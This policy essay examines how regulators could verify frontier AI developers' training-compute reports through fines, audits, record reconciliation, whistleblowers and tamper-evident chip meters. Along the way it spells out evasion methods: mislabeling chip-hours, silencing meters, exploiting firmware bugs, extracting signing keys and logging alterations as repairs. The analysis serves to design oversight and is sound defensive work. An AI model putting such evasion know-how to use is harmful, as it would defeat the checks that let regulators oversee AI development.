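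New York also charges $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a missing or false ownership statement. The EU's 3% fine reaches $400 million for a company with a turnover of about $13 billion, so it could deter the largest developers.

Another gap in the California and New York laws is that their penalty clauses apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish a report when it releases the model, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't. This matters because companies that have just reached the compute threshold have the most to gain from under-reporting.

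### What other losses add

For a licensed company, losing permission to train would cost much more than a fine. Leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $7.2 million a day, so an eight-week suspension would cost about $400 million. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work, but its next model would still be late. Legislators could also base the length of the delay on the offense. A company that started training 60 days before its license arrived might have to wait 120 extra days before releasing the model. If it had a 50% chance of getting caught, it would gain no time on average.

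Federal criminal law already lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gain from a crime, and it makes lying to a federal agency about something important a crime. In the example, twice the gain is $400 million, which equals the break-even sanction at a 50% chance of detection. But prosecutors would have to prove the size of the gain, and no federal law currently requires developers to report training compute, so there is no federal report to falsify.

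Personal liability can deter people whom a corporate fine would hardly affect. The manager who approves a false report may get a bonus if the model comes out early, while shareholders pay the fine. The risk of prison would give that manager a reason to refuse, and executives would ask more questions before signing.

Investors can sue if a company misled them about a serious legal risk, and customers can leave. The resulting losses could be larger than any fine, but they are hard to predict. A company that sells to governments or banks has a lot to lose from a reputation for false statements. Customers might care much less if the lie was about how many operations a training run used and the model worked well.

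### What courts can do

Once a regulator suspects a false report, a court can order the developer to hand over documents and order its employees to testify under oath. The regulator would ask for job records, chip invoices, budgets and any messages about how to prepare the report, within the legal limits on searches. In the earlier example, the developer said 80,000 of its 100,000 chips were serving customers when they were being used for a training run. Its engineers would have exchanged thousands of messages about keeping that run going, and it would be hard to delete them all without anyone noticing.

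Sworn statements would make these cases easier to prove. Chief executives of American public companies must certify their financial reports, and one who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A compute law could require the same from the executive responsible for training.

The statement should cover both the total and the facts behind it: how many chips worked on the model, for how many hours, in which number formats, and which jobs the company left out. One of the earlier examples came to anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the counting method, and an executive could honestly swear to several of those figures. But an executive who states that 20,000 chips did the training, knowing that it was 100,000, can't later blame the discrepancy on the counting method.

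California's existing ban on false statements might not cover a false operation count. The ban applies to statements about catastrophic risk and about the developer's own safety framework, and it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. In such a case, the attorney general would probably have to sue over the documents that the developer failed to publish.

Courts also can't act until somebody sues. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their AI laws, and that in California also, only the attorney general can seek the fines. If an attorney general has other priorities, a competitor that obeyed the law can't bring the case instead.

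Lawsuits take months or years, and a 100-day run may be over before the first hearing. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California emergency shutdown authority over AI, along with mandatory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). An official with that power could act within days, but would still need evidence of what the chips were doing.

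### Four levels of audit

Auditors can look for problems before anyone suspects them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a developer. The levels cover safety and security in general, but each has different implications for hidden training:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Evidence about compute | Would it find an undisclosed run? |
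|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The company's own statements about training | No |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Records of how the company allocated compute, samples of training logs, staff interviews | No |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring, a full account of compute use, access to all relevant staff | Yes, if it is large |
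| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Signed evidence from chips, surprise inspections, tests of hardware samples | Yes, even if it is fairly small |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

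The audits that developers could undergo today would miss a hidden training run. AAL-3 calls for cryptographic records of training, which developers don't yet routinely produce. AAL-4 doesn't replace hardware, because it depends on signed evidence from chips.

But those levels describe audits of a whole company, including its safety tests, security and decision-making. A compute audit is much narrower, and doesn't need to establish whether the model could help someone build a weapon or whether the company's safety culture is sound. An auditor with AAL-2 access to compute records, and permission to investigate discrepancies, could probably catch a report that misstated compute by a factor of five. The auditor would have to drop the assumption, which Brundage and colleagues build into AAL-2, that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

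An audit's cost is modest for a company of this size. Renting 100,000 chips for 100 days at $3 per chip per hour would cost $720 million, so even an audit costing $5 million a year would add less than 1%. If that audit raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the sanction needed to deter a violation worth $200 million to the company would fall from $2 billion to $400 million.

### Reconciling the records

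A financial auditor doesn't just read a company's books. It also asks the company's bank how much money is in the account. A compute auditor can do the same with records that other companies hold. For the 100,000-chip run, it would compare:

| Record | Who else has a copy | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The seller and the server manufacturer | 100,000 chips |
| Power bills | The electricity company | About 240 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, if the chips were busy throughout |
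| Scheduler logs | Usually nobody | How the company divided 240 million chip-hours among its jobs |
| Sales and usage records | Customers and payment companies | Enough customer traffic to occupy 80,000 chips |

The chip purchases and power bills would match the developer's account, because it told the truth about how many chips it had and that they were busy. The false part is in the scheduler log, the only record that no outsider holds. The customer records would contradict the log, even if the developer claimed to have given the service away, because free users also generate traffic.

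The auditor can also pick chip-hours at random and look at the code, inputs and results of the job running then. If the developer mislabeled a tenth of the chip-hours it attributed to customers, 29 random picks give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabeled chip-hour. If the developer mislabeled 1%, the auditor needs about 300 picks for the same chance. The auditor has to choose the hours itself, and the developer has to keep the code and results long enough for the auditor to examine them.

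Records from outside don't show number formats or recomputation, so the auditor would still need the training code and the chips' performance counters.

Legislators also have to give auditors this job. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), but the audits cover safety plans, not compute. A new Virginia law only directs officials to study whether licensed verification organizations would work (DLA Piper, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers. Adding a compute reconciliation to the Illinois audit would be a fairly small and worthwhile change.

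### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can ask about a job while it is running, whereas an auditor who visits once a year has to reconstruct what happened. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and he writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

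To check compute reports, an evaluator would need access to the job scheduler and to the meetings where managers allocate chips. If the scheduler listed 80,000 chips as serving customers while engineers complained about training failures on the same chips, the evaluator could find out the reason that day. An evaluator would also be useful under a licensing law, because a developer would find it hard to start a 100,000-chip run before receiving a license if an outsider were on site.

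The arrangement depends on the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who relies on the developer for access or future work may avoid awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they call for research into other ways to pay them. A regulator could choose the evaluator and charge the developer a fee. The evaluator should also have a legal right to report directly to the regulator, because a confidentiality agreement could otherwise stop it from sharing what it knows.

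### Who inside a lab would know?

Several hundred employees might know roughly how large a training run on 100,000 chips was, but very few would know what the company had told the regulator. If the company falsely reported 20,000 chips, and that figure appeared only in a confidential filing, an engineer who had spent three months working on the run would have no reason to report anything.

A regulator could, at almost no cost, require the developer to show the reported figures to everyone who worked on the training run, so that each of them could notice if they were false.

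The number of informed employees makes a large difference. As a rough illustration, suppose that each has an independent 1% chance of reporting a false figure. Then:

chance that somebody reports it = 1 − 0.99^(number of people who know)

| People who know | Chance of a report | Sanction needed to deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $2.1 billion |
| 69 | 50% | $400 million |
| 200 | 87% | $231 million |

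Employees' chances of speaking up aren't independent. Colleagues hear the same explanation from the company's lawyers, own shares in the same company and see what happens to anyone who complains, so 200 people might all stay silent for the same reason.

### How often do insiders expose fraud?

Employees expose a substantial minority of corporate frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the federal securities regulator. Journalists and industry regulators found many of the others, and no single group was reliable alone.

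The study covers only detected frauds. The same economists later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected, so the chance that an employee exposes a given fraud is well below 17%.

In a 2024 survey of about 1,900 fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and about half of those tips came from employees. Outside auditors found only 3%. But most of the cases involved people stealing from their own employer. Reporting a colleague who steals from the company is easier than reporting the company itself, especially for employees who have become rich from its success.

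Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are often available in health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Whistleblowers also risk their jobs. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they had been fired, pushed out or given a much different job for exposing the fraud.

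### Protection and rewards for AI employees

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update anyone who uses it every month on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

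California's AI law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes a safety researcher much better than an engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster or an accountant who pays for chips. The legislature also removed contractors from these protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

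For compute reporting, the gap is smaller than this suggests. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place and says other employees can still use it to report violations of the AI law. A cluster engineer who told the state that a required report was missing would probably be protected. But people who are unsure which of the two laws covers them may say nothing, and many of those who install and run data centers are contractors rather than employees.

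Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections, while New York's RAISE Act has none, according to DLA Piper. New York's general labor law still protects people who report violations, including some contractors. In the EU, the rules that protect whistleblowers in other fields have also covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

None of the three state AI laws provides for whistleblower rewards. The federal securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, but only for violations of securities law, so a false compute figure would qualify only if the company had also misled investors. If California paid the same share of its $1 million maximum fine, an employee would get $100,000–300,000, which is poor compensation for losing a job at a leading AI company and perhaps a career in the industry. The same share of a $400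 million sanction would be $40–120 million. Low fines therefore weaken deterrence both by making cheating cheap and by leaving little money to reward anyone who exposes it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for disclosing unaccounted-for compute as part of AAL-4. Bounties require no new technology, so they could be introduced before the rest of AAL-4.

### The Volkswagen test

The Volkswagen diesel case shows the risk of relying too much on courts, audits or whistleblowers. Volkswagen was a large, well-known company with a lot to lose, yet it cheated on official emissions tests for about six years.

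American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen put software in about 11 million cars worldwide that detected this kind of test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the duration of the drive. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

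The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions with portable equipment during normal driving. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models.

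The potential fine did not deter Volkswagen. American law allowed up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the first 482,000 cars that regulators identified. Volkswagen can hardly have expected to gain that much from them, so its managers presumably thought they were very unlikely to be caught. This supports the view that severe penalties do little if nobody expects to face them.

Insiders didn't expose the software in time either. Engineers began designing it in 2006, and dozens of employees eventually knew about it. The important disclosure came in August 2015, when an employee ignored instructions and explained the software to California regulators. By then the road tests had been public for more than a year.

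Courts worked well after Volkswagen's emissions cheating was discovered. The company pleaded guilty to crimes including obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. American courts sentenced one employee to more than three years in prison and another to seven. The scandal cost the company more than €30 billion in total, and its shares lost about a third of their value in two days.

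### What does this mean for a developer's own instruments?

Volkswagen's software controlled how the engine behaved during the emissions test. A developer is in a similar position if it runs the chips, the scheduler and the program that collects the readings, and it could produce logs that are consistent but false.

Volkswagen's cars really did emit less during laboratory tests, so cryptographically signing the readings wouldn't have exposed the cheating. Regulators needed a measurement in ordinary use that the software couldn't anticipate. Similarly, an auditor of AI training should choose which hours to examine after they have passed, compare the developer's logs with records held by other companies, and sometimes connect its own power or network meter. Signed totals of chip operations would add another source that the developer doesn't control, but the developer could still give a false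 explanation of what the operations were for.

Outsiders can't attach a meter to a private data center the way they could to a Volkswagen, which anyone could buy and drive. They can test a released model, but its quality gives only a rough idea of its training compute. Independent measurement therefore won't happen unless the law gives someone access.

However, Volkswagen's deception relied on a small piece of software that few people needed to understand, while mislabeling 80,000 chips for 100 days would affect the daily work of many teams. A closer parallel would be a developer that changed one line in its reporting program so that it counted 16-bit operations correctly but missed most 4-bit ones. Two engineers could do that, and an auditor who checked only the program's output would not detect it.

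### When do these institutions fail?

Courts, audits and whistleblowers fail first when few people know what a training run is for. A company's own AI agents could increasingly choose experiments, start jobs and write the job descriptions in the scheduler. If that left ten people who understood the purpose of a large run, instead of 200, the illustrative chance of a report would drop from 87% to 10%. A regulator could respond by making a named person approve every job above a certain size and by requiring developers to keep the agents' instructions and logs for auditors. If that person signs hundreds of approvals a day without reading them, the approval rule achieves little, and signed totals from the chips become much more valuable.

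Hardware doesn't solve the problem of weak or captured regulators. An agency without technical staff can't interpret an auditor's report or a signed chip total, and one that is too close to the industry may ignore both. Hardware would at least preserve evidence for a later government or court. Having several independent sources of information also helps, such as auditors whom the developer doesn't choose and employees who can report to more than one authority.

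Small fines are the easiest weakness to fix and currently the most serious. With a maximum fine of $1 million, a developer that gained $200 million from a violation would still be $199 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught, so a perfect meter on every chip would not deter it. Better hardware would be a poor investment until sanctions are large enough for detection to deter violations.

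### Completeness, permission and accuracy

Courts, audits and whistleblowers are best at confirming that a developer has reported all its large runs. A run on tens of thousands of chips leaves plenty of records and witnesses, and an auditor can see that 29,000 chips have no declared purpose without making precise calculations. A run on a dozen Rubin racks leaves weaker evidence, because a small team could operate it.

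They are also good at showing whether a developer had permission when it started a large run. The start date appears in messages, job records and people's memories, and courts are used to establishing dates. The developer's best defense would be that its early work was only an experiment, so the law should specify which jobs need a license, for example those above a certain number of chip-hours.

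Courts, auditors and whistleblowers need the most help from hardware with accuracy. Insiders and auditors can expose a report that is wrong by a factor of five, but they can't tell 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP from 1.05 × 10^26 without knowing how busy the tensor cores were and which number formats the cores used. For a one-time total near a threshold, an auditor could get this information from the chips' existing counters and compare it with the training code. A monthly limit on how developers divide their compute, as in Senator Becker's bill, would be much harder to enforce this way, because a few percentage points would matter every month and only a handful of people might know that someone had shifted that much compute.

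## Is it enough that tampering with a chip leaves evidence?

A developer that owns its data center can open its chips at any time. If it stopped a chip's secure meter from counting, the chip would keep signing reports, but they would be false. Chip designers can try to prevent tampering or settle for ensuring that it leaves evidence. For a domestic company that reports its training compute, evidence is probably enough, because hiding a large run would mean altering thousands of chips in a building that inspectors can enter. The argument is much weaker for firmware changes, which leave no physical mark.

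### Seals, hard materials and erased keys

O'Gara and colleagues separate three kinds of protection:

- Tamper evidence doesn't stop anyone from interfering, but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. A numbered seal across the lid of a chip's housing is a simple example.
- Tamper resistance makes interference too expensive for some attackers, though not for all. A manufacturer could embed the meter in a material that is hard to work with, so that getting at it takes time and special tools.
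- Tamper response is something the hardware does when it detects interference. IBM sells security modules, small devices that store cryptographic keys, which erase those keys if somebody breaks in.

A sealed enclosure can combine all three. Petrie and Aarne describe one with a fine electrical conductor running through its walls. Cutting the wall changes the conductor's resistance, which makes a sensor trigger the response. A battery keeps the sensor working when the machine has no power. Another design needs no battery, because the chip derives its secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure itself. Damage to the enclosure changes these irregularities, so the chip can no longer produce the key.

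In the design by Petrie and colleagues, when the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the key that the chip uses to sign its reports, and it can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Erasing only the key suits a reporting law better. The chip keeps working but can't sign its next daily total, so the regulator learns of the problem within a day without sending anyone. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that somebody investigate any chip that misses one.

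False alarms are another reason to prefer the mild response. Suppose each enclosure triggers by mistake once in 100 years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have about 270 false alarms during a 100-day run. If each alarm erased a signing key, an inspector or technician would have to check 270 chips and issue new keys. If each alarm destroyed a chip instead, the developer would lose 270 chips and might have to restart part of its training each time.

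Erasure can also destroy evidence. A developer that wants to hide a chip's log could open the enclosure on purpose to trigger erasure, then blame an accident. The regulator should therefore have the daily totals and the hashes of the logs before anything goes wrong.

Fully sealed enclosures for AI chips don't exist yet. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on the market had the highest physical-security rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware, all made by IBM or Private Machines. An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. Seals and cameras are much easier to add to a data center.

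### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a chip is "tamper-proof" without saying who might attack it. He distinguishes three tiers:

| Attacker | Likely method | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Mostly software: weak firmware protection, disguised work, mistakes in license checks | Signed firmware, secure boot and a root of trust, so that cheating costs more than complying |
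| Well-resourced group outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips | Stronger physical protection, again to make cheating cost more than complying |
| State | Laboratory work on individual chips, or a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture | Evidence that inspectors can find later, by examining chips or comparing them with a registry |

Ansari proposes relying on evidence of tampering mainly when the adversary is a state, because no affordable chip can withstand an attack by a national laboratory. He compares this to the way International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. He thinks even a state could hardly afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time.

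The same reasoning applies at least as well to a domestic company, which has less skill and is easier to inspect and punish. It also fills a gap in the defenses that Ansari lists for companies. He cites a RAND report that found the security features on chips like the H100 don't protect the chip itself from physical attack. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the attestation of commercial confidential-computing systems. A regulator therefore can't assume that a valid signature comes from a chip that hasn't been tampered with, even when an ordinary company owns it.

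### Why traces might be enough

The case for relying on evidence has four premises:

- The company will still be within reach of the courts when somebody discovers the tampering.
- Inspectors can return to the same chips.
- A broken seal will lead to an investigation.
- Hiding a large run means altering many chips.

A leading AI developer is easily within reach of the courts because it has offices, bank accounts and executives in the country, and it can't move 100,000 chips abroad overnight. A small company set up for a single run might dissolve before anyone opened its machines to check for tampering, so the regulator would have to inspect them sooner or ask for a deposit.

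Inspectors need only a legal right of entry to make repeat visits. CNAS concludes that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Petrie and Aarne also consider it enough for checking what chips have done, but not for guaranteeing what they will do in future.

A broken seal shows only that somebody opened the housing, so the regulator needs to investigate further. It can then go to court for the company's records. If a company has altered its meters, one chip could therefore expose the whole scheme, and the sanction has to be large enough for that risk to deter tampering.

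Altering many chips would also require many people. If each alteration took two hours, disabling the meters on 71,000 chips would occupy about 180 people full-time for 100 days. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company afraid of whistleblowers would have only a few trusted employees alter a small number of chips, which it could report as "lost" if an inspector asked for them.

Relying on tamper evidence depends on chips being slow to alter. If bypassing a meter took one minute, one technician could bypass the meters on 71,000 chips in about 150 working days. Chips that rely on tamper evidence therefore still need a little tamper resistance, enough to keep one person with simple tools from altering all of them.

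### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

In the earlier example, 100,000 chips performed 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To bring the signed total down to 10^26, the developer would have to disable the meters on about 71% of them. A randomly chosen chip would then have a 29% chance of being untouched. The chance that four are all untouched is 0.29^4, or 0.7%, so inspecting four chips would find an altered one more than 99% of the time.

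Smaller lies need fewer altered chips. The table applies the sampling formula to 100-day runs on H100s, where the developer wants the total to come out no higher than 10^26:

| True size of the run, FLOP | Meters to silence | Chips to alter | Inspections for 95% | Inspections for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10^26 | 71% | 71,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 29,000 | 5 | 7 |
| 1.25 × 10^26 | 20% | 7,200 | 14 | 21 |
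| 1.05 × 10^26 | 5% | 1,500 | 59 | 90 |
| 1.01 × 10^26 | 1% | 290 | 299 | 459 |

Even 59 inspections are not many for a regulator that deals with a handful of large developers. Nearly 300 inspections would be a lot of work to catch an excess of 1%, which is smaller than ordinary disagreements about padding and recomputation.

These figures assume that inspectors choose from the chips that worked on the run. If the developer owned a million chips and the inspectors chose from all of them, they would need 41 inspections instead of three to have a 95% chance of finding one of the 71,000. They would need about 2,000 inspections to have the same chance of finding one of 1,500.

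Inspectors can start with the chips that reported suspiciously little work instead of choosing at random, because a silenced meter shows less work than the meters on neighboring chips. The developer could make every meter show 29% of the true count so that no chip stood out, but then every chip would have been altered, and the first inspection would find tampering.

An inspector may also overlook an alteration. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. A mediocre seal is still good enough to catch a developer that misreports a run by a large amount. If inspectors recognized only half of the altered chips they examined, they would need 11 inspections instead of four for the largest run in the table, and 119 instead of 59 for the run that was 5% over.

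### Firmware changes leave no broken seal

The sampling argument fails if the developer can falsify the count without breaking any seals. Secure boot prevents the developer from loading its own firmware, but the manufacturer's signed firmware can still contain a bug that lets someone change the count while the chip is running. With two or three helpers, a person who found such a bug could exploit it on all 100,000 chips in an afternoon, and even an inspection of every seal would not reveal the tampering.

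Petrie and Aarne list this as one of several ways a company might try to get around domestic rules. A developer could find the flaw on its own or buy information about it. If the regulator noticed, the developer could say that the chips had malfunctioned or hackers had broken in.

Updates fix a flaw once someone has reported it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring updates regularly, for example every three months. But a 100-day run could be almost finished before the next update, and an update doesn't correct the counts the chip has already signed. After a serious flaw is discovered, the regulator would have to treat older totals as no more reliable than the developer's own records.

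An inspector could also test a meter by giving the chip a job of known size and seeing how far the count rises. But altered firmware could count correctly whenever it recognized a test, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected one. A safer check is to compare the meter's signed totals for past hours with the operations that the training code called for. However, an auditor would do the same work if there were no secure meter, so relying on this check removes part of the reason for having one. Good engineering by the manufacturer matters more than any seal in protecting against firmware attacks.

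### Repairs break seals too

Large clusters need constant repairs, and some repairs require opening a chip's housing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites 419 interruptions that Meta recorded in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones, or roughly 330, to hardware. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 3,700 hardware failures in 100 days. If repairing each failure broke the seal on a different chip, 3.7% of the seals would be broken without any tampering. The real share would be lower, because some faults are in cables or other parts outside the housing.

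This hardly affects the search for a big lie. If 71% of the chips had been altered, an inspector who examined four would expect to find about three with broken seals. If repairs were the only cause of broken seals, the chance of finding three or more among the four would be about 1 in 5,000.

A developer could still hide a small excess by recording its alterations to chips as repairs. The run that was 5% over the threshold used about 30,000 chips, which would have around 1,100 hardware failures in 100 days. If the developer recorded its 1,500 alterations as repairs, the number of repairs would more than double. That should attract attention, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* recommends screening clusters for suspicious failure rates. But hiding an excess of 1% would add only 290 false repairs, which the developer could blame on a bad batch of chips.

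Petrie and Aarne explain that an enclosure for a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for a single chip, because it wouldn't have to fit closely around each type of chip. But anything inside might need repair, and opening the enclosure once would expose every chip in the rack. With 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks, and 3,700 failures would average nearly three per rack. Only about 7% of the racks would finish the run with their original seals. Designers could include spare chips so that a rack keeps working after a few failures, but for existing data centers it seems more practical to seal the smaller housings and keep good repair records.

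The regulator couldn't send somebody to 37 repairs a day, but it could give the developer numbered seals and let the developer's own technicians replace them, provided they record each replacement. The manufacturer can confirm some of these records, because it knows which failed chips customers have sent back.

### A technician acting alone

Someone may alter chips without the company's executives knowing. A cluster manager might disable some meters to stay within an internal budget, or a contractor might bypass a faulty sensor to finish a repair sooner. The evidence would look the same as if the chief executive had ordered the tampering.

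If the law punished only deliberate tampering by the company, companies could escape punishment by blaming a technician. But imposing the full penalty for every altered chip would tempt managers to hide any they found. A sensible compromise would be to make the company responsible for keeping its meters intact, fine it moderately for each unexplained alteration, and reserve the heaviest penalties for cases where managers knew or chose not to ask. A company that found and reported an alteration itself should face little or no fine.

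The number of altered chips would help show who was responsible. One contractor might alter 20 chips, but it would be hard to believe that nobody running the cluster had noticed 71,000 meters that weren't reporting.

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's staff have physical access to them, so the developer would need their help to tamper with anything. Sakurai's TEE Anchor would let an outsider check that a machine belongs to a particular organization. The organization signs a certificate for the identity number built into each processor, and if somebody compromises the machine, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Sakurai assumes that the organization is trustworthy and that attackers can't get into its buildings. Those assumptions fit a cloud company fairly well, but the scheme doesn't help against a developer that owns the building.

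### Copied signing keys

A developer that obtained a copy of a chip's private key could use an ordinary computer to sign any compute total it chose. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that someone with physical access might be able to extract such keys. They propose identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead, because these are harder to copy than a key.

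If each chip has its own key, the developer would have to extract a key from every chip whose total it wanted to falsify, so the numbers in the table still apply. But extraction might leave less obvious traces than a silenced meter, so the inspector should connect a trusted computer directly to the chip and read the meter on the spot. If the developer has been signing false totals elsewhere, the chip's real count will be higher than the last total reported for it.

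A key that many chips share is far more dangerous than one unique to each chip, because an attacker who extracted it from one chip could forge reports for all of them. Inspecting four chips out of 100,000 would have a 0.004% chance of finding the one that was tampered with. Manufacturers can avoid the problem by never putting a shared secret on the chips.

### Inspections that come too late

A yearly inspection might happen long after a 100-day training run has ended. The delay matters much more under a licensing law than under a reporting law, because by then the developer may already have released the unlicensed model.

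More frequent inspections would shorten the delay cheaply. An inspector who examined four random chips every month would probably discover the scheme with 71,000 altered chips on the first visit after the alterations. The 100,000-chip run takes 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the inspector would discover the scheme at about the time the run crossed the threshold. Enclosures that erase their signing keys when tampered with would shorten the delay further.

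The developer could also get rid of the evidence by scrapping the chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about three years, and a developer might retire some of them earlier. The law could require the developer to give notice before selling or destroying a registered chip, and to keep the chip for a few months so that an inspector can examine it.

### What would a court accept?

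A broken seal is weak evidence in court if the developer can argue that it was already broken, that it came from another chip, or that the inspector broke it. The regulator can prepare for these arguments before any dispute begins.

Each seal should be unique. A printed number is easy to copy, but a seal can also have a random pattern, such as scattered metal flakes, which the manufacturer photographs when it attaches the seal. The inspector photographs the seal again before touching anything and compares the two pictures. Somebody should also test how often heat and vibration damage this type of seal on a working chip, because the developer's lawyers will ask whether normal use could have caused the damage.

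A custody record lists everyone who has had control of a chip, from the factory to the data center, and every time someone opened it. Each entry should include the date, the people present, the reason, and the numbers of the old and new seals. Two people should sign it, and the developer should send the regulator a hash of the records every day so that nobody can later invent a repair to explain signs of tampering.

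Video can support these records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends monitoring a data center's entrances and pointing cameras at the chips, to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. According to the paper, existing fences and cameras are likely enough to monitor the perimeter if both sides can use them. A domestic regulator wouldn't need to watch continuously, because the developer could store the recordings and an inspector could ask for the hours around an unexplained opening.

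The developer should also have a duty to report and explain every failed meter, broken seal or lost chip within a few days. Prosecutors could then prove a violation by showing that a seal was broken and the developer hadn't reported it, without having to prove how many operations an altered meter had missed or what the developer intended. The duty would add little work for honest developers, since they have to record repairs anyway.

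Regulators already take a similar approach to ordinary meters. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), which covers instruments such as electricity meters, requires enough protection that anyone affected "can have confidence in the result of measurement". A seal on an electricity meter won't stop a determined customer from tampering with it, but a broken seal makes it harder for the customer to offer an innocent explanation.

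The law also needs a rule for replacing the missing count. For an unexplained alteration, the regulator could assume that the chip had run at its peak speed since the last inspection it passed. The regulator would then attribute about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP to an H100 over 100 days, two and a half times what it performs at 40% utilization, so disabling a meter would raise the developer's total. For a documented repair, using the average count from neighboring chips would be fairer.

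### When is resistance still needed?

Evidence of tampering found later can't help if the harm is immediate and permanent. The clearest case is the theft of model weights, because nobody can recover the copies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore calls for comprehensive tamper protection on accelerators that handle protected weights, and says the response to an attack may include erasing sensitive data. Developers have their own reasons to want such hardware, so a regulator may eventually get better enclosures without requiring them.

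License gates also need tamper resistance, because anyone who disabled a gate would immediately have full use of the chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that the enclosure must therefore be able to disable the chip before an attacker gets past the gate. A domestic regulator that relies on job schedulers and court orders has much less need for this protection.

Tamper evidence isn't enough for chips that are smuggled or that their owners move abroad, because the regulator's inspectors can't examine them. The hardware in these chips has to withstand tampering or stop working when it occurs, and an attacker may be willing to spend a great deal to defeat either protection.

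## What may the state lawfully collect from a developer's chips?

A law could very probably require American developers to report how many operations a training run used. The case for a continuous feed from every chip is weaker, and the case for routinely collecting model weights is weaker still. The more a reading reveals, the more legal trouble it causes, so it helps to compare three of them:

- a periodic total, such as one FLOP figure per model or per quarter
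- a continuous feed of each chip's activity, for example once a minute
- a stored snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, as in Shavit's scheme

### When is collecting a reading a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant from a judge before they search. It also protects companies, though less strongly than people.

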